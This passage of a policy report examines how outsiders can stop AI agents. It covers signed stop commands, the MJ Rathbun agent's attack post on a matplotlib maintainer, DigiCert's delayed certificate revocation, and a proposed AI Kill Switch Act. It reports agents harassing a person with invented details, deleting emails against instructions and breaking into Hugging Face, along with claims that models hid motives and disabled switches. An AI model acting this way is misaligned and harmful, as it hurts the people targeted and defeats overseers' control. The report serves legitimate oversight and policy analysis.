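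A valid signature proves who sent the command, but not that the sender has any right to stop this agent. A site's owner has a strong claim to send an agent away from the site, but a much weaker one to end the agent's other work. The encrypted connection that browsers already use shows which site a page came from, but not who wrote a given passage, and anyone can write on a Wikipedia talk page. The command would therefore have to be somewhere only the owner can edit, like robots.txt. Lee and colleagues see their messages as a stopgap until sites and agents have such an authenticated channel. The channel wouldn't do much for the bicycle shop, which is complaining about letters, not visits to its website. Some authority would first have to confirm the shop's right to interfere.

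The check should also be in the driving program rather than the model. If the program verifies the signature and ends the loop, the agent stops no matter what prompts the model has been given. But the operator controls the driving program and can remove the check. An honest operator might keep it in case the agent makes a mistake, such as using the wrong address list, while the malicious operators that KILLBENCH is meant to stop would delete it before starting the agent.

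## An agent on a private machine with an unknown operator, February 2026

In February 2026 an agent named MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. For most of a week nobody knew who was running the agent, so people could not complain to its operator.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running an agent on one's own computer. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, the agent's GitHub account dated from 31 January, and on 10 February it submitted a change to matplotlib meant to make the library faster. Shambaugh turned it down. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to take part in every contribution, and he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then wrote a 1,100-word blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, using personal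 information from the web and some invented details.

Shambaugh gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four blog posts. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without being told to, a 20% chance that its operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. GitHub's records show activity day and night for 59 hours, with the attack eight hours in, which fits an agent better than a person. 404 Media is more cautious in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, because a lot of supposed agent behaviour elsewhere had turned out to be the work of humans. An outsider would have had to close the same accounts in any of these cases.

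### Six more days

The agent soon apologised, but the attack stayed online. On 12 February Willison (2026) described the agent as "still running riot" across many software projects.

Shambaugh asked everyone with an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. Anybody could have claimed it, so he asked the owner to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator's only reply was "you should act more professional".

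Shambaugh had wanted to see the history of the agent's "soul" document, a plain text file that sets its personality. Both the operator and the agent could edit the file, so its history might have shown who added lines such as "Don't stand down". The operator published the final version but said they didn't know where that line came from.

The account was inactive by 20 February. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* quotes a notice on its profile that the agent would "cease all activity indefinitely" and that the operator was deleting its machines. The agent had therefore been active for at most three weeks, including six to nine days after the attack, before its operator stopped it. The only explanation in the notice was that things had got "messy". Shambaugh had asked the operator to shut the agent down, but his first post had also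 drawn more than 150,000 readers, and the publicity may have mattered more than the request.

Deleting the machines probably destroyed the best evidence of who wrote what. It also didn't guarantee a permanent stop, because anyone can build a very similar agent by combining the published soul document with OpenClaw and a model.

### What the outsiders could have done

| Outsider | What it could have done | What it did | What would have continued |
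|---|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh | Block the account from his own projects and report it | Refused the code, replied in public, appealed to the operator | The blog, and contributions to other projects |
| GitHub | Suspend the account and take down the blog | No known action | The agent, with a new account and another host |
| Model providers | Close the operator's accounts | No known action | The agent, on another model |
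| OpenClaw's makers | Change future versions | No known action against this agent | Every copy already installed |
| Server company, if there was one | Suspend the server | No known action | Anything on the operator's own computer |

The last row is uncertain because the operator deleted both a virtual machine, which could have been on a home computer, and a virtual private server, which people normally rent. Part of the agent may therefore have run at a hosting company that could have switched it off, but no outsider knew which company to ask.

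GitHub had the most power over the agent. The web address in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* shows that GitHub also hosted the blog, so one company could have removed the hit piece and stopped the code contributions on the same day. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account because he wanted a public record, but GitHub could presumably have frozen the account and left the pages up.

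Whether GitHub should have done this is less obvious. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, and one commenter on the forum Hacker News called the phrase "hit piece" overblown. A host that removed every unfair blog post about a named person would remove a lot of human writing. The stronger reason to act was that an apparently unsupervised program was taking up volunteers' time by sending code to many projects.

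Other people tried to stop the agent directly. Two readers commenting on Shambaugh's third post said that people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with the Claude refusal string, which a Wikipedia editor used against a different agent the following month. MJ Rathbun carried on, perhaps because its operator switched between models from several companies. The string may have hindered the investigation more than it hindered the agent. Chatbots often stopped partway through when Shambaugh asked them to research the case, and the two readers suspected the string was the reason.

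### Why self-hosted agents are the hardest case

The furniture shop's agent depends on five companies, any of which can interrupt part of its work. An agent on its operator's own computer can work without most of them.

No supplier can withdraw OpenClaw, the program that drove the agent. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, and according to *Agents Unleashed*, a newsletter article, people installed it millions of times within days of it becoming popular in late January. Mac minis sold out as hobbyists bought them to run agents around the clock. OpenClaw's makers have no customer accounts to close, and anyone can copy and change the code. The agent's GitHub profile, crabby-rathbun, listed a copy of the code.

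Sometimes even the owner of a private machine can't stop an agent on it remotely. *How AI Assistants Are Moving the Security Goalposts* describes how OpenClaw began deleting the e-mails of Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, despite instructions to ask first. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

The operator can also replace accounts easily. Moltbook, a social network for agents, required only an unverified account on X, and Krebs on Security (2026) reports that it had more than 1.5 million registered agents within a week.

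That leaves the model, but OpenClaw's settings let an operator list fallback models, including open-weight ones on the same machine. A small one needs about five gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary laptop has. It would write much worse code than a leading hosted model, but writing an insulting blog post doesn't take much skill. Once the agent runs on such a model, no model company can close its account or see its requests. MJ Rathbun's operator had achieved part of this by rotating between providers, so that no single company saw everything the agent did.

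Shambaugh wrote in his first post that no "central actor" could shut such agents down, and that finding out whose computer one runs on is impossible in practice (quoted in Slashdot's *Autonomous AI Agent Apparently Tries to Blackmail Maintainer Who Rejected Its Code*). Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* goes further and argues that AI systems outside the control of any person or institution were probably unavoidable. MJ Rathbun wasn't one of these, because its operator could message it at any time and eventually deleted it, though this was of little use to Shambaugh that week.

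### What an outsider can still reach

A self-hosted agent still needs other people's services to affect anyone. MJ Rathbun could not offer code to matplotlib without a GitHub account. If GitHub had suspended the account, the operator could have opened another, but the new account would have had no history, and projects could have chosen to distrust new accounts. Repeated suspensions would have slowed the agent down, though distrust of new accounts would also have made it somewhat harder for human beginners to contribute.

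Payments, when there are any, are a better lead to the operator. Hosted models and rented servers cost money, and a card payment can usually be traced to a name. But an agent running an open-weight model on a home computer may leave no bills except those for electricity and internet service.

The internet provider knows which household is behind a network address and could disconnect that household. This would take everyone in the house offline to stop one program, and the operator could reconnect the machine through a phone. The provider would also need the agent's address, which GitHub could probably see but Shambaugh couldn't.

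Identifying the operator would create more options than any of these, but Shambaugh had only public traces. The activity records helped show that an agent was acting, but its active hours mostly reflected when American users replied to it. He later found a few clues to the operator's location and kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt. In one comment, the agent wrote that it had been deployed by "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which was its own account.

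### Linking an agent to a person

Shambaugh called for rules that would require agents to identify themselves, make their owners traceable, and oblige platforms to enforce both requirements. Alan Chan, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and various co-authors had already worked out much of the technical side. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes attaching an identifier to some of an agent's outputs, such as a purchase. The simplest kind would show only that an agent was involved. A unique identifier could link the action to a particular agent and to its user, developer and deployer.

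*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) assigns an ID to each running instance, much as a registration number identifies a single Boeing 747. The model's name isn't specific enough, and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that a fingerprint of the model is also the same for every agent using that release. That paper prefers identifiers that agents can generate cryptographically, without a central provider. These would be unique, but a victim couldn't tell from one whom to call.

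An ID could still help several companies act against the same agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares it to the process number that lets a computer's administrator restrict one program and leave the others running. OAuth tokens can't serve this purpose because they don't link an agent's activity across services, or a sub-agent to the agent that created it. If MJ Rathbun had used the same ID on every service, GitHub could have reported that ID to each of the model providers, and they could have searched their own traffic for it.

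Newer proposals would also make a person answerable for the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would tie each registered agent to an identified legal person, which could be a company, and to the documents setting out what the agent may do. It compares this with a tiered scheme by the legal scholar Werbach, in which the basic tier gives an agent only a unique identifier. The standard tier also records the agent's function, responsible deployer, access to data and degree of autonomy, and offers deployers some legal protection to encourage them to register.

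A public register would have exposed MJ Rathbun's operator to a large, angry crowd. Some Hacker News users sympathised with the operator's wish to stay anonymous, while others objected that the operator was using anonymity to escape responsibility after the agent had attacked someone by name. A register could avoid this exposure by passing complaints on to the operator and releasing the name only for good legal reasons.

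Contacting the operator might not have been enough, though. The operator already knew that people were angry and let the agent continue. A message from Shambaugh on the first day might have led to another short instruction to be professional. The operator would have found a complaint harder to ignore if they could have been named in a lawsuit.

### Operators who won't register

A commenter on Hacker News objected that people who use agents abusively "are not going to be registering their agent use with anyone".

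*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes requiring agents that take economically significant actions to register and show credentials, and requiring businesses to check those credentials, much as banks check their customers. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm. Unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system, and presenting false credentials could be a crime. Someone could still run an unregistered agent, but few lawful businesses would deal with it.

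This could work quite well for payments, where companies already verify identities. It would probably have made no difference to MJ Rathbun, because contributing free code and writing a blog are hard to count as economically significant. The proposal also adds no checks for people who act for themselves, so an agent could avoid registration by passing as a person. Amazon had this problem with Comet. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* accepts that services used by both people and agents may struggle to require IDs, and that thieves could steal them. GitHub could avoid the first problem by verifying every user, but millions of people would then lose their anonymity because of a few agents.

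Registration would be more useful against careless operators. The furniture shop has no reason to hide, and the bicycle shop's owner could find an emergency number in a register at two in the morning. MJ Rathbun's operator is harder to classify, because they hid behind separate accounts but came forward within a week. Someone who mainly wanted to see an agent fix scientific software might have registered it if GitHub had required registration to contribute.

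Widespread registration would also make it easier to act against unregistered agents. At present, a platform that blocks unidentified agents also blocks many harmless ones. If most harmless agents carried IDs, GitHub could suspend an unregistered agent as soon as it recognised one, with much less risk of stopping legitimate work.

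## A customer sues to keep its certificates alive, July 2024

A victim can use a register to find out which company to call, but that company may still refuse to act. In July 2024 DigiCert, one of the largest issuers of web certificates, had a written duty to revoke 83,267 of them within 24 hours. It could have revoked them in about an hour and a half, and at first it planned to meet the deadline, but it took five days. The case did not involve AI, but a cloud or model company that receives a demand to stop a customer's agent would face much the same pressures.

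A web certificate is a file in which an issuer vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to whoever controls a domain name. A browser checks the certificate before it treats a site as genuine. If a criminal gets a certificate for a bank's domain, visitors may type their passwords into a fake site without any warning. Issuers and browser makers therefore agree on common rules through an industry body, the CA/Browser Forum. An issuer must revoke a certificate within 24 hours of getting evidence that its check on who controls the domain was unreliable. The 24-hour limit covered every listed fault until the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) gave issuers up to five days for faults that pose no immediate threat.

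### The missing underscore

A customer can prove control of a domain by adding a random string from DigiCert to the domain's DNS records, the public entries that tell computers where to find a site. If the string is used as a subdomain name, the rules require an underscore in front of it. After a redesign that began in August 2019, one part of DigiCert's system left out the underscore and didn't check for it. Engineers fixed this by accident in June 2024.

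DigiCert (2024) told customers that the danger was a chance match between the random string and a real subdomain, and that the odds were practically negligible. A commenter on Mozilla's public bug tracker gave a more worrying explanation. Some companies let anyone create subdomains under their own domain, but block names that start with an underscore so that users can't get certificates with them. Without the underscore, a user of such a service might have passed DigiCert's check. The commenter's account is more convincing because it explains why the rule requires an underscore and not just a longer string. DigiCert's incident report doesn't mention any certificate that an impostor obtained this way.

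An outside researcher had raised the problem weeks earlier, according to Rowley's *DigiCert*, the company's report on the bug tracker. On 3 July the researcher asked whether certificates without the underscore needed revoking. DigiCert's staff repeatedly asked for the serial number of an affected certificate. The researcher didn't supply one, and later said this had been a test of whether DigiCert would acknowledge the problem. DigiCert's engineers confirmed the fault only on 27–28 July. Jeremy Rowley, who led the compliance team, wrote that he had not taken the report seriously enough, and resigned. A company could easily respond to the bicycle shop's owner in the same way, by asking for an account number that only the furniture shop knows.

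DigiCert and commenters disagreed about when the 24-hour limit began. The engineers had found the cause by early on 28 July, but DigiCert counted from 22:36 UTC on 29 July, when it had a list of certificates and notified the 6,807 customers who held them. Commenters said the limit should run from when the issuer learns of the problem, which would mean the deadline had passed before any customer received the notice. The list also included certificates that weren't faulty, because DigiCert's records didn't show which strings had included an underscore. DigiCert decided to revoke every certificate that might be faulty.

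### Twenty hours to a restraining order

One of the customers was Alegeus Technologies, which runs the software behind many Americans' health benefit accounts. On 30 July it sued DigiCert for breach of contract in federal court in Utah and asked for a temporary restraining order, which bars someone from acting until a judge can consider the matter properly. DigiCert's lawyers say the court granted the order about an hour after Alegeus filed the motion, without hearing from DigiCert. Their account is in Rowley's second report, also called *DigiCert* (2024), where other staff continued the discussion after he left.

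The order barred DigiCert from revoking the certificates of 72 Alegeus websites for seven days, or until a hearing if that came sooner. The court issued the order about 20 hours after DigiCert's notice and less than four hours before the deadline.

The CA/Browser Forum slide deck *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025) summarises Alegeus's case. A judge deciding whether to grant such an order considers whether the applicant would suffer irreparable harm, whether it is likely to win, which side would suffer more, and what the public interest requires. Alegeus argued that revocation would cut people off from their healthcare accounts and expose Alegeus to penalties and lawsuits. It also said that a seven-day delay would not harm DigiCert, and that DigiCert had caused the problem.

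*Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), a blog post, quotes Alegeus's statement in its filing that it had to coordinate the change with hundreds of clients, and that its contracts generally promised them much more than 24 hours' notice. Alegeus was partly responsible for the emergency because it made those promises even though it knew about the 24-hour rule.

The main contract that Alegeus gave the court contained nothing relevant about revocation. DigiCert's right to revoke without notice was in separate terms of use, which the contract incorporated by reference. A judge with an hour to decide may well not have seen them. The people most at risk from a delay were visitors to any site for which an impostor held a certificate, and nobody represented them in court.

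Alegeus did have one good argument. A reader of the blog post pointed out that Alegeus had plainly authorised its own certificates, so leaving them valid for a few more days posed little danger. Matt Palmer, a critic of such delays, argued in *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system*, a discussion started by Ladd (2024), that anyone who wants to keep a doubtful certificate has to prove it is safe. He compared this to drivers losing their licences for driving drunk, even if they cause no accident. Palmer's rule makes sense for 83,267 certificates that nobody has time to check individually, but for these 72 the reader seems to be right.

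### From 72 certificates to all of them

The order covered fewer than one in a thousand of the affected certificates, but DigiCert delayed revoking all of them. Operators of telecommunications networks, cloud services and healthcare systems had told it that they couldn't replace their certificates in time without interrupting critical services. DigiCert had refused every request for more time, so it had no record of which customers had a good reason.

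DigiCert discussed the problem with browser makers during the night and morning before the order. Google's Chrome team replied that it had no authority to grant exceptions and that DigiCert was in the best position to weigh the risks. The team added that it would not punish DigiCert for this delay alone. Fifty-one minutes after receiving the court order, DigiCert decided to extend the deadline to 3 August.

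When customers heard that exceptions might be possible, they sent about 500 requests for a delay. DigiCert tried to pick out the exceptional cases, but reviewing the requests took so long that it gave up and applied the same final date to everyone. Most of these customers probably had no exceptional reason, since their main complaint was "not enough time". Some had mistaken DigiCert's e-mail for a phishing attempt. The extra days still helped, and heise's *DigiCert*, a German news article, describes a large telecommunications company scheduling weekend shifts to replace several thousand certificates.

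It is hard to tell how much the court order contributed to the delay. DigiCert's staff once wrote that making an exception for one customer had led to the flood of requests, but their revised report puts more weight on the critical services and the talks with browser makers. The order alone can't explain the delay, because DigiCert could still have revoked the other 83,195 certificates on time.

The lawsuit ended quickly. Alegeus replaced its certificates, DigiCert revoked the old ones, and on 2 August the two companies jointly asked the court to lift the order. DigiCert revoked the remaining web certificates the next day.

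One commenter argued that DigiCert could have avoided the dispute by revoking the certificates first and notifying customers afterwards. That would have left Alegeus no time to sue, but it would have broken healthcare sites without warning. Someone who wants to stop an agent has a similar choice, because a warning that lets hospitals prepare also gives a hostile operator time to go to court.

### When stopping pays

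A simple model helps to explain why a company might refuse even a justified demand. Suppose the company considers only its own costs. It complies when

p × s × H > C

Here p is the chance that the demand is justified, H is the harm that stopping would prevent in that case, s is the share of that harm the company would bear itself, and C is what stopping would cost the company.

Suppose that p is 0.5, H is $10 million, s is 0.05 and C is $1 million. The company expects to lose $250,000 by carrying on and $1 million by stopping, so it refuses to stop. Stopping would avert $5 million of expected harm, but nearly all of that harm would fall on other people. The next table changes one or two of these invented figures at a time.

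| Situation | p | s | Company's expected loss if it carries on | Company's cost of stopping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.05 | $250,000 | $1,000,000 | Refuses |
| A law makes it liable for a quarter of the harm | 0.5 | 0.25 | $1,250,000 | $1,000,000 | Stops |
| The requester covers 80% of its costs | 0.5 | 0.05 | $250,000 | $200,000 | Stops |
| The evidence is nearly conclusive | 0.95 | 0.05 | $475,000 | $1,000,000 | Refuses |
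| Nearly conclusive evidence, and the requester covers 60% | 0.95 | 0.05 | $475,000 | $400,000 | Stops |

Better evidence isn't enough by itself in this example, because even if the company were certain that the demand was justified, it would expect to lose only $500,000 by ignoring it. Liability works once the company bears more than 20% of the harm.

An indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone's losses, helps only if it is broad enough. A requester would prefer to pay only if the demand turned out to be mistaken. The company would then bear the cost of stopping only when the demand was justified, so its expected cost would be p × C. Because p cancels from both sides of the inequality, the company complies only if s × H exceeds C. Here s × H is $500,000 and C is $1 million, so it still refuses. Such a promise discourages frivolous demands, but the bicycle shop's owner probably couldn't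 afford to make one.

The same reasoning applies to much smaller amounts. If the wrong letters would do $20,000 of harm and the mail company would bear 1% of it, the company would lose $200. With an even chance that the complaint is justified, ignoring it has an expected cost to the company of $100. That would hardly pay for someone to read the complaint carefully at two in the morning.

For DigiCert, C consisted mostly of angry customers and possible lawsuits. The restraining order raised C sharply for 72 certificates, because revoking them would have meant defying a court. A cloud company's customer could raise C in the same way by suing to keep an agent running. C can also include lost business, as it would for Perplexity if it kept its shopping agent off Amazon. In the discussion that Ladd began, Mike Shaver worried about what would happen if customers found a restraining order cheaper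 than replacing their certificates. If operators of agents found suing cheaper than stopping their agents, every halt request would carry the risk of a lawsuit.

The model leaves out people whom the stop itself would hurt, such as patients who can't reach their health accounts. A company that had to pay for all $10 million of the harm would stop whenever the demand had more than a 10% chance of being justified. At a 15% chance, stopping would avert $1.5 million of expected harm, but if it also cost the company's customers $3 million, it would do more harm than good. Penalties for refusing, which some bills propose, could therefore make companies too quick to stop as well as correct those that are too slow.

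### Browsers that can reject an issuer

Browser makers gave DigiCert its strongest reason to comply. Each browser trusts only issuers on an approved list, and removal from a major browser's list could destroy an issuer's business. About a month before the incident, Google had announced that Chrome would remove another issuer, Entrust, for repeated failures, many of them late revocations. The threat of removal adds a large potential loss to the left side of the model's inequality, though visitors still bear most of the harm.

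The threat to reject an issuer's certificates is less credible when a large issuer delays only once. DigiCert had about 20 million valid certificates, according to heise, and rejecting them all would have disrupted far more sites than the faulty ones did. Chrome's policy of judging an issuer's whole record is reasonable, but it meant DigiCert could expect to remain trusted after one late revocation.

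The nearest equivalents for agents are the companies whose services agents need. Salesforce removed Drift from its app store, and a payment company could likewise reject agents from a software company that repeatedly ignored justified halt requests. This might work well on the company that built the furniture shop's agent, but it would hardly affect a hobbyist running OpenClaw at home, who needs no platform's approval to start an agent. Browser makers also have written rules that issuers helped to draft, and a public record of each failure. Without similar rules and records, it would be hard to tell a justified rejection from a commercial ban like the one Perplexity accuses Amazon of imposing.

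### Plans for revoking thousands at once

Mozilla's *Enhancing CA Practices* describes a policy that took effect in March 2025, under which Mozilla grants no exceptions to revocation deadlines. Issuers must require customers by contract to cooperate with revocation, and must warn them not to use public certificates on systems that can't tolerate revocation. Issuers also need a tested plan for revoking large numbers of certificates, and an outside assessor has to check the plan.

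CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) records that issuers voted 29 to 0 in July 2025 to require such plans industry-wide, with only Entrust abstaining. Issuers have to test the plans every year. An earlier Mozilla draft would have made them revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates as a rehearsal. In the discussion *MRSP 3.0*, an issuer objected that its contracts didn't allow it to revoke customers' working certificates for practice.

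DigiCert made its own changes too. It trained more staff to find affected certificates, set a six-hour target for listing them, and removed "exceptional circumstances" from its procedures.

These plans are probably the easiest part to copy for agents, because much of DigiCert's trouble was organisational. A cloud or model company could decide in advance who may order a stop, how staff will find the right accounts, and what evidence they need. It could also put its right to suspend an agent in the main contract, where a judge would see it. It couldn't rely on a clause forbidding customers to sue, since DigiCert's lawyers advised that courts would not enforce one.

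Mozilla's refusal to grant exceptions is harder to copy for AI agents. A customer with a revoked certificate can install a correct one the same day, and with good automation nobody needs to notice the change. DigiCert has since adopted a standard, ARI, that lets customers' software check whether to replace a certificate early. This reduces C directly. But stopping an agent leaves its work undone, and if the fault is in the agent, there may be no corrected version to install. A company that supplies hospitals would therefore do better to agree on a few exceptions beforehand than to sort through 500 requests in an afternoon.

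A plan also doesn't guarantee that an issuer will revoke certificates on time. Issuers needed a plan by 1 September 2025, according to Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events*. The Chinese issuer SHECA still missed a revocation deadline of 13 October and proposed to finish by 21 October, as wangjiatai (2025) reported in *SHECA*.

### Letting permission run out

The industry is also relying less on revocation. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47, in steps from March 2026 to March 2029. The ballot explains that revocation is unreliable because several parties must act and browsers must get current information from elsewhere. An expiry date is in the certificate itself, and the browser enforces it without anyone having to decide.

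A certificate found faulty at a random point in its life has, on average, half of that life left. That is 199 days under the old limit and about 23 under the new one, which is still far too long to wait for expiry instead of revoking when a criminal has the certificate. The rules also allow short-lived certificates, limited at first to ten days and later to seven, and exempt them from the 24-hour rule. A faulty seven-day certificate would expire in three and a half days on average, which is less time than DigiCert took to revoke its faulty ones.

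Expiry achieves little if the issuer renews a certificate based on the same faulty check. The ballot therefore also cuts how long an issuer can rely on an old domain check, from 398 days to 10. Many agents lack a similar limit, because the program that runs them renews their access tokens automatically and nobody checks whether the agent is still doing what it should.

The payment company could instead let the furniture shop's agent pay refunds for eight hours at a time and require someone at the shop to confirm each extension. With the owner on a plane and nobody else awake, the refunds would end when the eight hours ran out. A fault that began at a random moment would last four hours on average and never more than eight. The bicycle shop's owner wouldn't have to find or persuade the payment company. The payment company has to enforce the limit, because the shop could remove a timer from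 its own driving program.

Expiry might also make lawsuits like Alegeus's less effective. A restraining order normally forbids an action, and Alegeus only needed to stop DigiCert from revoking certificates Alegeus already had. If an agent's permission had expired, its operator would need the court to order the payment company to grant a new one, and that order is probably harder to get within an hour.

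Harmless agents would also stop whenever somebody forgot to confirm them. An agent working through the night might halt halfway through a job. Staff who have to confirm dozens of agents a day will soon do it without looking. Certificate issuers can avoid this by automating renewal, because a computer can check who controls a domain. Nobody has an equally simple test for whether an agent is behaving properly, so a person still has to check. And an operator who wants a harmful agent to continue will confirm it every time, so the agent will keep running unless the payment company refuses the extension and accepts losing a customer.

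## What the law lets outsiders order, and how often harmful AI is stopped

A payment company may stop an agent even if doing so loses it a customer, provided the law makes refusing more expensive. Almost no laws do this yet. In the United States, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, proposed one, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue halt orders to large AI companies, but it was still a bill in December 2026.

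### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to developers of the most powerful AI systems, according to its sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill defines these developers mostly by money. It would cover a company that operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power, or a product that incorporates such a system. The company must also offer the technology to others through a programming interface or hosted service and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that.

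A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut down the whole system. Anthropic could evidently do most of this in June, when it withdrew two models within hours of the export-control directive. OpenAI would have had more work to do, since it seems to have had no single switch to stop its tests in July. The department would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an older version.

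### When the government could order a stop

The bill's text is narrower than the power described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), which covers models that the government deems too dangerous. The Secretary would act through the head of CISA, the cybersecurity agency, and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Before using the power, they would have to determine that a "covered incident" had already happened.

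An AI system causes a covered incident if it interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, or hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. Unintended behaviour counts if it kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. The remaining category is loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

An incident can count as loss of control however little damage it does. An official could perhaps apply the term to MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh, if the operator really didn't order the attack and a covered company supplied the model. But any order has to be proportionate to the incident, so closing the operator's account would be easier to justify than withdrawing the model.

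A company that receives an order must preserve the model and its activity records, tell operators and users as far as it can, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then check, for example by an audit or an inspection. Hugging Face had no such check in July. The department's check covers only the company's own technology, so it would not detect a message that an agent had left in someone else's queue.

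The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and a request that gets no answer counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill doesn't forbid that court from suspending the order sooner, and courts can act quickly. Alegeus got its restraining order against DigiCert in about an hour. Perez points out that the order has no time limit and that the bill sets no conditions for switching the system back on.

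Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports maximum penalties of $2 million a day for lacking the required switch and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its models, $20 million is about 15 times its average daily revenue from them. For a company that earns $50 billion, it is about 15% of that daily revenue, so obeying an order to withdraw every model could cost more than the fine. The Attorney General could also sue to enforce the order, and few companies would want to defy a court.

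The bill gives companies almost no protection from liability. They get 30 days to correct trivial violations and technical defects, and the information they submit is exempt from freedom-of-information laws, but they get no immunity from lawsuits by customers who lose money when an agent stops. A company that obeys a government order would probably have a good defence. One that stops an agent at a victim's request would not, so it might prefer to wait for an order. The bill would not help the bicycle shop's owner, whose complaint will never reach the Secretary of Homeland Security.

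### Incidents and companies outside the bill

The break-in at Hugging Face might not count as a covered incident. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test of their hacking ability. The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents reached the internet, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could respond that the exclusion still applied.

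BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reports that Lieu and Moran introduced the bill in light of OpenAI's admission. But the copy of the bill on Lieu's website is time-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI made its role public, so the drafters probably wrote the exclusion without knowing about the incident.

Lieu also complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly" invoke an export law against Anthropic's models in June. His bill would probably not have helped, because the Secretary could not have issued an order without a covered incident. Officials were worried that people could misuse Fable 5, and nobody had publicly shown that the model had escaped control or caused deaths or large losses.

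The bill might cover a cloud company that sells access to models, as Amazon does, in that role if it earns enough from them. It would not cover a company that only rents out the server running an agent's driving program, or the mail or payment company. Perez notes that none of the bill's measures applies to the servers, chips or electricity. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have required some operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut them down.

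The bill also doesn't cover most operators. The furniture shop uses an agent but doesn't sell the technology, and the hacking firm in Colgan and colleagues' example probably doesn't either. The company that licensed the model to the hacking firm might be covered, but it has no means of stopping the agent.

A company that only publishes a model's files for download probably doesn't offer it through a hosted service "or other similar mechanism". Homeland Security could try to extend the definition, since it must consider how companies release their models, but the company would still have nothing to switch off. Lieu seems to be thinking mainly of closed models. In CNBC's *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he argues that the bill is urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" are already hacking other companies.

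### The argument in Congress

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* questions whether a kill switch would work at all. It reports that AI models have already been caught trying to copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives and disable a switch. Lieu agrees that AI systems can resist intervention, and gives this as a reason to require a switch. Both points have some merit. A law can't bring back a copy that has reached another country, but most models still run on machines their owners control.

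TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* notes that developers might find a kill switch hard to build. The bill partly addresses this by leaving the details to Homeland Security, but it gives the department only 90 days to write rules for technology that differs from company to company.

The Senate's version is the AI Emergency Button Act, which John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to advance by unanimous consent in mid-September, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection defeats such a request. In *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, Bolt (2026), who agrees with Paul, reports that the senator objected because of the risks and because lawmakers needed to understand AI regulation better. The attempt was unlikely to succeed anyway, since senators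 were already saying that none of the chamber's AI bills would move, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

Supporters deny that they want to hold AI back. The BBC quotes Moran as saying that AI should keep advancing and that people should keep the ability to control it. A month before the bill appeared, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal.

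In June, officials cut off Fable 5 on evidence that looks weak, which is probably the best argument for caution. The bill would make such a cutoff harder by requiring a defined incident and a report to Congress. If officials still made a mistake, a company that used its full 48 hours and then waited five days for an answer could be without its model for a week, and the answer could be a refusal.

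### Stop powers in other laws and proposals

Besides the Kill Switch Act, CSET's Feldgoise and colleagues mention three other American measures: an executive order by California's governor, Senate bill 5417, which appears to be Kennedy's, and a bill by Representative Thomas Kean of New Jersey. Some of the proposals would let officials order a stop, but CSET mentions none that would let a victim do so. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government block dangerous models and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the AI newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

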